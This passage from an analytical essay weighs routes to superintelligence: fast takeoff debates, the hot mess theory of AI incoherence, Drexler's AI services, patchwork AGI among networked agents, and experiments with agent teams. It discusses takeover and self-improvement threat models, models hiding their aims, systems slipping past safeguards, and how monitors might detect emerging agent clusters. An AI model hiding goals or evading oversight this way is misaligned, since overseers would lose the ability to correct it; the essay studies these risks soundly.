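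The total is much less certain than the shares, because it applies to models trained with tens of thousands of times more computation than those in the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and a cruder way of varying the gap gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The two big changes accounted for most of the total in every case. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become a large part of training.

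This history supports Yudkowsky's view more than Hanson's. Over eleven years, one change of architecture seems to have mattered more than all the smaller changes combined. But no project used it to pull far ahead of the others. The Google researchers who invented the Transformer published it in 2017, so everyone could use it. Its advantage kept growing as developers spent more on computing, so a single large breakthrough led to years of steady improvement.

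Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers with large budgets gained far more from the same ideas than those with small budgets. An idea might even make small models worse and large ones better. Someone without much hardware could then discard a breakthrough because it made their small model worse, so far fewer contributors may be able to recognise the most valuable ideas than to come up with them.

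### Turnover at the top

Evidence about who is ahead favours Hanson's view. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the lead on its Capabilities Index had changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. Such frequent changes would be unlikely if whoever found the next insight left everyone else behind.

A few of those changes may reflect differences too small to matter, and a company that keeps its best model to itself does not appear on a public index. Frequent turnover also doesn't mean that many people are competing, since frontier models are expensive. The more serious limitation is that Yudkowsky's prediction concerns AI that can do AI research by itself. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, but engineers were still directing it. His view is compatible with a close race until AI reaches that point, so this evidence doesn't count against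 it, but the view is also hard to test in advance.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how capable AI would come about. Hanson's most likely scenario in 2008 involved brain emulations, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom*. He also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites its own source code, and he has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he defended in the debate. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* came closer than either, suggesting that the code would be small and that a learning process would create the mind.

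This affects how fast an AI could improve itself. An AI whose abilities are spread over billions of trained weights cannot get much smarter by editing a few lines of code, and will often need another training run. Forecasters commonly assume that capability is the product of algorithmic quality and training computation, so that a thousandfold better algorithm is as good as a thousand times more computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computation to exploit them. An automated laboratory could then invent a much better algorithm and have to wait two years for the hardware to use it. The truth probably lies between these extremes, but any dependence on scale makes takeover within hours less likely and favours whoever already owns the most chips.

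### The argument from messy development

If progress comes from many hands, one might hope that it will never produce a single powerful agent at all. The argument goes like this:

1. People build real AI systems piecemeal, adding parts and fixes for many different purposes.
2. A system that grows in this way is a bundle of habits without one goal.
3. So piecemeal development will not produce a unified superintelligence.

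The first premise is true of the ingredients, as in Marin's case. But pretraining adjusts all of a model's weights together to reduce one measure of error. Later stages use other measures, and the company then adds tools and filters, so the product is messier than the network. Even so, the product is much less of a patchwork than you would expect from the list of contributors.

The human brain is a well-known counterexample to the second premise. Evolution assembled it over hundreds of millions of years, without a plan, by modifying whatever was already there. The result is untidy, and people have conflicting desires, such as wanting to lose weight and wanting cake. Yet the same person can spend thirty years on a cathedral or a proof, and can notice that two habits conflict and suppress one. A mind built piecemeal can evidently be fairly unified, though this isn't guaranteed.

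Brains may have this unity because of natural selection. An animal's parts survive or die together, so evolution penalised parts that worked against the rest. Training puts similar pressure on a neural network because it scores the output of the whole. A loose collection of programs that different people wrote and maintain separately may not face any such pressure. The premise is therefore more plausible for an unmanaged group of AI systems than for a single trained model, and it becomes less plausible if someone starts rewarding the group for its joint results.

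### The hot mess studies

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google Brain, thought the human example supports the opposite conclusion. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, yet their behaviour is inconsistent and often self-defeating. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) wrote that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is "an extremely strong constraint" that should become harder to satisfy as a system gets smarter and more complex. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

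Sohl-Dickstein tested his hypothesis by surveying 15 people, without telling them what it was. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked these entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed set of goals explains what the entity does. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This included institutions, which were the closest of the four categories to a collective superintelligence.

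Rankings from eleven people are weak evidence. Anthropic's summary of the later work describes the respondents as experts, while *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes a survey that Sohl-Dickstein sent to his friends. The rankings are also based on impressions, and people know far more about a politician's contradictions than about an ant's. An ant also does fewer things that could contradict each other.

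Three years later Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error a model repeats consistently, and variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

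They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Newer models have overtaken all of these. The clearest result was that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This was not only because harder questions take longer. On the same question, the longer half of a model's attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but considerably more incoherent.

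Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy and did not hold for the Llama 3 family on general knowledge. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

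Error-incoherence is an awkward measure, most visibly in programming, where its value on any single test equals the model's success rate. Suppose a model's code fails a test in a share p of its attempts. Under the definitions that Hägele and colleagues use for these tasks, the error is p, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that always fails scores 0, and one that fails one time in ten scores 0.9.

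*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same complaint more generally. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. This objection weakens the claim that capable models are messier, because some of the increase in incoherence may only mean that they make fewer consistent errors. It does not explain away the result about long reasoning, where accuracy barely differed. The critic also objects that the paper more or less assumes that models don't hide their aims. A model that did could answer every test question correctly and still have a goal that nobody wanted.

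Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave consistently optimise one fixed objective. But systems that play good chess are also a tiny fraction of possible systems, and training finds them because developers select for them. Developers have a commercial reason to select for coherence too, because companies want agents that stay on task for days.

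### Incoherent but not harmless

Even if the hot mess theory is true, it does not make AI safe. A reply to Sohl-Dickstein in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* sets out the argument that safety would require, which is that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it plans more coherently, that more powerful agents are less coherent, and that the powerful therefore cannot harm the weak. The reply calls this "obviously wrong", and the first premise is indeed false. Sailors and settlers wiped out the dodo within about a century of reaching Mauritius, partly by hunting it and partly through the pigs and rats they brought. Nobody planned to exterminate it, and many of those responsible probably gave it little thought.

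*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, however coherent it is. Large effects in a direction that people did not choose can be fatal whether or not any system is aiming for them. Coherence still matters for defence, because an opponent with a stable goal will look for ways round a safeguard, while an erratic system will not search systematically for a gap but may still stumble through one.

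Hägele and colleagues expect incoherent AI to fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they do not claim that this makes it harmless. They also worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, its learning errors and its variance may both shrink as it improves. The flaw in the objective would then be the main source of error, and the model would coherently pursue the wrong goal.

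Pooling answers could have a similar effect. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from E attempts at each question, for E up to 32, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same. If a single attempt's error were nine parts variance to one part bias, averaging 32 attempts would reduce the variance to 9/32 of a part. The incoherent share of the error, which is the share due to variance, would fall from 90% to about 22%. They note that this is often impractical in the real world, where an agent cannot undo an action and try again. But a group of AIs that votes before it acts could be more coherent than any of its members, and voting would not remove a bias they all share.

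## How many AI systems could together amount to a superintelligence

Voting can make a group of AIs more consistent, but a superintelligence would need more from its members than agreement. People imagined superintelligence arising collectively long before there were AI agents. In his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, Vinge listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up", though he did not explain how.

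From the mid-1990s, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that the web and its users were turning into a "global brain". With Johan Bollen, he proposed a mechanism in which links between pages would get stronger each time someone followed them, roughly as connections between neurons do with use. If many readers went from page A to page B and on to page C, the software would add a direct link from A to C. The links would come to reflect which ideas people associate with each other, but the pages would still only hold text, and the readers would do all the reasoning. AI agents make the idea more interesting because the network's nodes can now do some of the reasoning themselves.

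### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a version called Comprehensive AI Services, which involves no brain or awakening. A service, in his sense, performs a bounded task and delivers the result. His main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superhuman translator might have more knowledge of history, chemistry and philosophy than any person, but it would use that knowledge only to translate and would need no plans for the future of the world.

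In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services. If the collection covers nearly every task, and each service is far better than people at its own task, the collection meets the definition of a superintelligence even though no single service is general. When a client requests a task that no existing service can do, development services build a new service for it. They interpret the request, ask the client questions, suggest designs, build and test a system, and improve it after people have used it.

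Drexler argues that a collection of AI services could improve itself. If advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do, and better AI will speed up the development of better AI. This is Good's intelligence explosion spread across an industry. No system has to rewrite itself, because some services improve the tools used to build others. A translation service, for example, never changes its own code. Drexler thinks self-transforming agents would be harder to build than these services and would add nothing that clients need.

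The argument shows that an intelligence explosion does not require a single self-improving agent. It does not settle whether developers would be content with bounded services, and on that question events since 2019 have partly gone against Drexler. Many people now translate text with general language models that also write code and give medical advice, and AI companies sell agents that pursue open-ended projects. Drexler has been more accurate about where improvement takes place. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, but it does not change its own weights as it works, and people set up a separate training run to produce the next model.

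Drexler did not think a world of AI services would be safe by default. He listed ways services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build, and he wanted more study of the conditions under which a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

### The patchwork hypothesis

The most detailed recent account of the collective route comes from Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, which they revised in May 2026, argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, meaning a network of agents with complementary skills, each of which falls short of AGI. They present Drexler's model as a precedent. But his services are bounded products that somebody ordered, whereas the patchwork could form without anyone having set out to make it. (If a company built AGI from modules on purpose, it could at least add safeguards as it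 went, so Tomašev and colleagues worry more about the spontaneous case.)

The argument starts from the unevenness of current AI. A model may solve a problem that would challenge someone with a PhD and then fail at something trivial. Agents are uneven in different ways, even when they use the same model, because developers give them different scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and directs its steps. Scaffolding built for one field contains knowledge of that field and makes the model follow the field's methods, which tends to make the agent better in that field and worse in others.

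An agent that can't do a task well may route it to whichever agent has the best skill or the right tool. If no agent is good enough, the network can split the task into parts, restate it, or have several agents work on it together. A coordinating agent, or orchestrator, might do the routing. Agents might also find one another through public directories, or buy skills in a market where prices show which skills are scarce. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both tightly organised groups, such as fully automated firms, and looser systems that resemble financial markets.

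All of this requires the agents to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, published in 2024, gives agents a standard way to find out what a tool or data source offers and to use it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a standard way to describe their skills to each other and exchange tasks. Such standards greatly reduce the number of connections programmers have to write. If 100 agents each need a separate connection to each of 1,000 tools, programmers have to write 100,000 connections. With a common standard, each agent and each tool needs only one, or 1,100 in all. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may do as much to bring about general capability as better agents do.

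Anthropic and Google designed these protocols, but they don't decide which agents connect or what the agents do together. A patchwork that grew on the protocols would therefore be organized more like Wikipedia than like Linux. In some ways it would be less coordinated than either, because Wikipedia's editors know they are writing an encyclopedia, while contributors to the patchwork might not know they are building a larger system.

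### A financial report by four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a request for a financial analysis. An orchestrator, Agent A, has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no member can do it alone.

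This is a modest achievement. Agents B and D differ from Agent A mostly in their tools. If Agent A had a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code, it could probably write the report alone, as many commercial agents do. Agent A also has to know what a financial analysis consists of to hand out the parts, and has to judge whether the results fit together. It therefore had most of the understanding from the start, and the example shows ordinary division of labour.

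To show a new general capability, the group would have to handle tasks its members weren't chosen for, such as drawing up a vaccination plan or dealing with a disputed inheritance. If Agent A can divide up all such tasks sensibly, it is itself close to being AGI, with the other three as its tools. Otherwise, a person has to assemble a new team for each task, and the group's generality comes from that person.

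A third possibility is that the network routes tasks well although no single member understands them. An economy does this when prices direct steel, timber and labour to a building site whose plans hardly any of the suppliers have seen. If a network of narrow agents could do the same for almost any intellectual task, it would be a real patchwork AGI. But the members of an economy are people, who already have general intelligence and can learn a new trade when demand changes. An agent that can only read financial filings can't do that, so the network would need something like Drexler's development services to make the specialists it lacked.

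### Gradual or sudden onset

A patchwork of agents could reach general capability slowly, as the agents acquire skills and more of them connect. Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace to depend on how cheaply firms can replace human work with agents. When firms adopted electricity and computers, they first had to reorganise, and measured productivity fell for a time before it rose. The network will stay sparse if agents remain expensive to install, but if common standards make installation almost free, it could become dense before anyone can build the infrastructure to keep it safe.

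It could also happen suddenly, through a better orchestrator. Suppose a project requires ten decisions about which agent should do what, and one wrong choice ruins it. An orchestrator that chooses correctly 80% of the time will complete about 11% of such projects (0.8 to the tenth power). One that chooses correctly 98% of the time will complete about 82%. The network would go from usually failing to usually succeeding without any change to the other agents.

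This resembles Bostrom's scenario of a web-based system that lacks one crucial ingredient, and a good orchestrator is a plausible candidate for that ingredient. It also shows how many small contributions could produce a jump in capability, because a large stock of skills may be of little use until someone finds a good way to combine them. The numbers overstate the jump a little, because real projects can often recover from a wrong choice, so weak orchestrators will do better than 11%. Tomašev and colleagues add that people might introduce the new orchestrator by hand, that it might arrive through an automated process, or that a patchwork might not need one.

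### People inside the network

The network could hire people to supply skills that no agent has. This could make the hypothesis trivial, because AI agents plus enough capable humans can already do anything that humans can do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider how much the people decide. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expertise or physical labour, they count the result as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". A network that pays a technician to run a blood test would qualify, but a doctor who consults five AI systems would not.

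The condition is reasonable, but it fits badly with another part of the paper, where Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI as a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". People who orchestrate the work are coordinating it, and they usually choose its aims as well. By the paper's condition, such an economy would be a human organisation with very good tools, and would not count as a patchwork AGI even in the weaker sense. The difference also matters for safety, because people who still set the objectives can notice when something goes wrong and change course.

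### How anyone would know

A company that builds a single model can test it, but a patchwork of AI systems has no obvious moment of arrival and nobody responsible for testing it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a patchwork AGI exists once a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of cognitive domains to count as general. They suggest tracking how complex a task the best teams of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of abilities. Monitors could also map which agents message each other and look for stable, busy clusters that might be turning into "intelligence cores". If there is never a clear threshold, monitors would have to rely on trends.

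The requirement that the group solve tasks no member can solve alone is too easy to meet. The four agents with their financial report meet it, and moving the search tool from one agent to another could even create a collective capability. A fairer test would be whether the team can still do things its best single agent can't when that agent has every tool in the network and as much computing power as the whole team uses. The requirement of breadth is much harder to meet, and it mostly determines whether a group qualifies as a superintelligence.

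Mapping the clusters is also hard in practice because the companies that own the agents keep separate records, and most don't want to share them. An outsider could map the clusters only if much of the traffic passed through a common platform. But somebody could slow down or switch off a network with such a platform, so the method would work best on the least worrying networks.

### Intelligence as a social product

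Tomašev and colleagues treat the patchwork as a possibility that deserves more attention. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go much further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*. They think the picture of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong", because intelligence has always come from social interaction. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence produced larger social units and owed little to individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues consider the system more intelligent than he was.

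Evans and colleagues find the same pattern within single AI models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Working with other researchers, they examined these texts from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that they read like debates in which different perspectives propose ideas, question and check them, and reconcile the results. They call this a "society of thought". To test whether it helped, the researchers primed the models to converse in this way and amplified the tendency. They concluded that the models' advantage in accuracy on hard problems came from the conversational structure and not merely from longer thinking. Models also became more conversational when reinforcement learning rewarded them only for correct answers.

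That last finding is the most impressive, because training produced debates that nobody had asked for. But a model that debates itself is still one system. The voices in its chain of thought all come from the same weights, and they presumably share many of the same blind spots. The experiment is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but poor evidence that more intelligence requires more systems. It may even suggest the opposite, because a model that can hold the debate by itself has less need of other systems.

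The historical argument has a similar gap. People could not copy themselves or enlarge their brains, so for thousands of years better organisation was almost the only way for humanity to get smarter. AI developers can make a model larger, train it for longer or run a million copies. Organisation may still turn out to be the best investment, but "almost certainly" is too strong, because the historical evidence comes from a species that lacked these alternatives.

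Evans and colleagues also describe a case in which it is hard to tell one mind from many. An agent with a difficult problem makes copies of itself and gives each a part. A copy that gets stuck does the same, and the society shrinks again once it has solved the problem. At its peak, thousands of agents might be at work. Yet they all descend from one agent, run on the same model and serve the task it started with, so the society could have many members and still have a single designer.

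### The claim that it is already here

A 2026 paper in the expert-insights series of RAND, an American policy research organisation, states that "A distributed superintelligence is already here." It argues that regulators focus too much on a handful of leading laboratories while millions of less advanced models, agents and applications spread faster than governments can track them. In the paper's account, these systems combine ordinary intelligence with the advantages of machines, such as speed, memory, cheap copying and low running costs. The paper claims that as the models and agents multiply and coordinate, they achieve together what no single model can, and that this amounts to a dispersed superintelligence.

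Under the definitions used elsewhere, a collective is a superintelligence only if it far outperforms today's firms and scientific communities in almost all domains. Being able to do what no member can is not enough, because that is extremely common among collectives, including string quartets. The RAND paper's criterion resembles the first half of the one that Tomašev and colleagues propose, but it doesn't require breadth.

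Many AI systems would count as one collective superintelligence only if they could work together on the same problem, at least sometimes. A million agents that each serve a different customer do a great deal of work, but only one agent works on each problem. If the collective includes its human users, it will almost by definition outperform humanity without AI, so doing so is little evidence that it is superintelligent.

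The policy argument holds whether or not the systems together count as a superintelligence. Open-weight models and stray agents could do serious harm well below that level, and regulation aimed only at the largest laboratories would not cover them.

### What if one model can do everything

The main objection to the patchwork hypothesis is that specialists matter less as general models improve. An agent that can search, read documents, write code and plan doesn't need other agents with those skills. Tomašev and colleagues support their premise partly by pointing out that current agents can't complete long tasks. They put the time horizon of most models on software tasks at less than three hours, a figure from work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. To calculate a model's time horizon, METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person and then works out the task length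 at which the model succeeds half the time.

The best models have now passed that figure. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May, the month Tomašev and colleagues revised their paper, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Their statement may still be true of most models, but the hypothesis is about where general capability will appear first, which depends only on the best models.

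Time horizons have limits as evidence. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a firm would not leave a model that fails half the time unsupervised for two days. The tasks are also mostly about software, so a model could have a very long horizon on them and still have bad judgement about people or be unable to work in a laboratory. METR's results therefore don't show that any one model is close to doing everything, but they do show that single models are quickly closing one of the gaps the patchwork was supposed to fill.

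Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to answer the objection with mathematics. They argue that one model serving many different tasks must compromise. In their simplest case, the model has a single weight, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on one task and (w + 1)² on another. Two specialists can each reach zero error, with w = 1 for the first task and w = −1 for the second. A model that has to use the same w for both does best at w = 0, where its error is 1 on each task. This penalty disappears if the model has a few more weights and can tell which task it is doing. Large models have billions of weights, and Liao and colleagues themselves later assume a model big enough to fit all its training examples.

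A more ambitious argument is that dividing a problem among specialists can reduce the amount of data needed to learn it. A problem has D dimensions if its inputs can vary in D independent ways. With N training examples, a single model's error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/D). If a router divides the problem among K specialists, and the hardest of their tasks has only d dimensions, their total error shrinks as K·N^(−1/d). With D = 20 and d = 4, the single model needs 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much data to halve its error, while the specialists need only 2⁴ (16) times as much.

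The enormous gap comes mostly from an unequal comparison. Liao and colleagues assume that real inputs fall into a number of simple, low-dimensional families, and they let the specialists use this structure while the single model learns as if the inputs could be anything. A single learner could use it too. Even a crude method that answers each new question by looking up the most similar examples would usually find examples from the right family, so it would learn at roughly the specialists' rate without a router.

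Liao and colleagues also expect the error to fall as agents are added, then rise again as routing becomes harder. This is plausible, but their formula doesn't imply it. The term that should fall is K·C/N^(1/d), where K is the number of agents and C is a constant, and it increases with K. It falls only if dividing the work more finely also makes the hardest task simpler, which may often be true but is a further assumption. They concede that real teams of agents often fail, which they attribute to bad arrangement.

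Specialisation can also happen inside a single model. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Marin 535B-A23B, a small learned router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so most of the weights are idle at any moment. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles dividing work among agents, but reply that agents can take many steps, use tools and form more complex arrangements. Even so, if dividing work among specialists is a good idea, a company can do much of that inside a product it controls.

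### The reply from cost

Even a general model that can do everything may be the wrong choice for most jobs. Tomašev and colleagues argue that frontier models are far too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often prefer a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still be slightly cheaper. According to a policy brief from Carnegie Mellon University (2025), lower running costs and freely available models should create opportunities for several specialised agents to work together, for instance to detect and repair break-ins to computer systems. The brief adds that organisations can keep more of their sensitive data in-house by running models on their own machines.

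A cheap specialist can be a better choice than a frontier model when failures cost little. Suppose the specialist charges $1 for a job and succeeds 90% of the time, while the frontier model charges $10 and succeeds 99% of the time. If a failure costs F dollars, the expected cost in dollars is 1 + 0.1F with the specialist and 10 + 0.01F with the frontier model. These are equal when F is 100, so a sensible firm hires the specialist if a failure costs less than $100 and the frontier model if it costs more. Coordination costs shift the balance towards a single model, because someone has to explain each job to the specialist and check the result.

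The cost argument is a good reason to expect many specialised agents, along with the markets and protocols of the patchwork. It is a much weaker reason to expect general capability to appear first among them. General capability requires solving hard problems as well as easy ones, and the hard and important problems go to the most capable model available, while cheap agents get the routine work. Based on cost alone, the likely outcome is a mixed economy in which a few general models do the difficult parts, including much of the orchestration.

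Tomašev and colleagues give a better reply when they point out that knowledge and access are dispersed. A model may be clever enough to diagnose a patient but lack the hospital's records, or understand a supply chain but lack the authority to place an order. Equally intelligent agents can therefore need one another, as two equally good lawyers do when they represent different clients. One agent can also read and do only so much at a time, and a team working in parallel can do more. Neither reason depends on any agent being stupid or narrow, so both will remain as models improve.

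This suggests that the collective route to superintelligence doesn't depend on the patchwork hypothesis. The hypothesis fails if a single model becomes AGI first, which looks more likely now than it did in December 2025. But many general agents with different tools, information and permissions could still form a collective superintelligence afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues also consider this possible, and warn of a rapid transition in which the network keeps improving its own parts and the connections between them. The network's members would probably be copies of a few models, so each company that trained one would have shaped the habits and blind spots of a large part of the network, even though none of them designed the whole.

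## Whether adding more agents adds intelligence

If a collective of AI systems consists mostly of copies of a few models, the value of an extra copy depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the others. Majority voting is a simple example. Suppose three judges each reach the right verdict 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five such judges reach 83.7%, and a large enough panel is almost never wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. Voting lowers accuracy if each judge is wrong more often than right. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time reach only 35.2% together.

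If judges who are each right 70% of the time all make the same errors, a panel of them is also right 70% of the time, however large it is. Copies of one model fall between this case and that of fully independent judges. Their answers vary because models generate text partly at random, but the copies share their training and therefore many of their errors. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. Its average is 70%. A majority vote of three copies is right 76% of the time. With a million copies this rises to 80%, because the majority is almost certain to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones.

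Groups do much better when they can check answers instead of voting on them, because then only one member has to be right. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a solution. This method works well for mathematics and programming, where software can often test the result, but not for foreign policy. If the model's chance of success is zero, extra copies only produce more wrong answers.

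### What groups lose

Most useful work involves dividing a job, not just repeating it, and dividing it creates extra work. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. One reason is that the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among 10 people to 4,950 among 100. AI agents read quickly, but a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, and every message from another agent takes up some of that space.

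*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for this effect in teams of agents that build web applications. As teams grew, the amount of text each agent processed fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. This doesn't measure how good the applications were, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size. But it suggests that coordination starts to reduce the gains from adding agents while teams are still fairly small.

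Some steps also have to wait for others. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast as one. Agents also pass on their mistakes, as when one misreads a figure and five others build on it. The network scientist Holme (2026) complains in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that people who expect superintelligence from groups of agents point to humanity's collective intelligence and forget its collective stupidity.

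### Smart groups and smart members

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation. They called this factor collective intelligence, by analogy with the general factor behind IQ scores. A group's collective intelligence was only weakly related to how intelligent its members were. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took more equal turns in conversation.

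Two papers challenged these findings in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data and found little support for a single factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups and turn-taking did not seem to matter. Woolley and several co-authors, led by Christoph Riedl, replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They found the factor again and reported that how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did.

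The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for AI than for people because an AI company can replace every member of a team with a better model at once.

### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents that had the same tools, instructions and total computation. The study tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line work. Each task went either to one agent or to one of four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and pooled their outputs at the end. In decentralised teams, agents sent messages directly to one another. In centralised teams, they reported to an orchestrator, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct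 messages. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

Results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms, which is like going from 40% to 72%. Tomašev and colleagues' example of patchwork AGI, a financial report produced by four agents, therefore comes from a field where centralised teams did well. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent at web browsing. But in the planning game, where each step limits the next, all four kinds of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%.

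By the study's measure, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose orchestrator checked the work before combining it. This is a disadvantage for groups without a coordinator, where nobody is responsible for catching other members' errors.

Kim and colleagues also found that once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's problems, adding agents tended to lower performance. There was less room to improve, but the agents still had to coordinate. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks. However, a superintelligence has to do things that single agents mostly fail at now, and those tasks are below the threshold. Teams may help there if the work can be divided.

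The fixed computation budget limits what we can conclude. A team had the same total computation as a single agent, so the experiment shows whether dividing a fixed amount of computation improves performance. In practice, someone who adds agents usually adds computation too. The statistical model summarising the results also explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back to test it.

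### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI took the opposite approach and used an enormous amount of computation on one problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that such a flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. According to the futurist Ramez Naam, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time during an 88-hour run.

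Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted that the result was controversial. A day later, TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof and that two mathematicians were disputing credit with OpenAI.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result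 is probably right, but the checking isn't finished. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven problems solved. It also reported a separate Navier–Stokes proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, which nobody outside their team had yet confirmed.

Even a correct proof would not show that the 10,000 agents were necessary. Noam Brown, who leads the public discussion of OpenAI's work on cooperating agents, has said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI doesn't know, because a comparison run would have been too expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the new model behind the agents. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, in an interview that the newsletter Understanding AI quotes. The same November article gives an example that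 fits his view. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, and described a division of labour between one person and one model. (He may of course have run many copies of it, and that proof also awaited outside confirmation.)

### Speed or harder solutions

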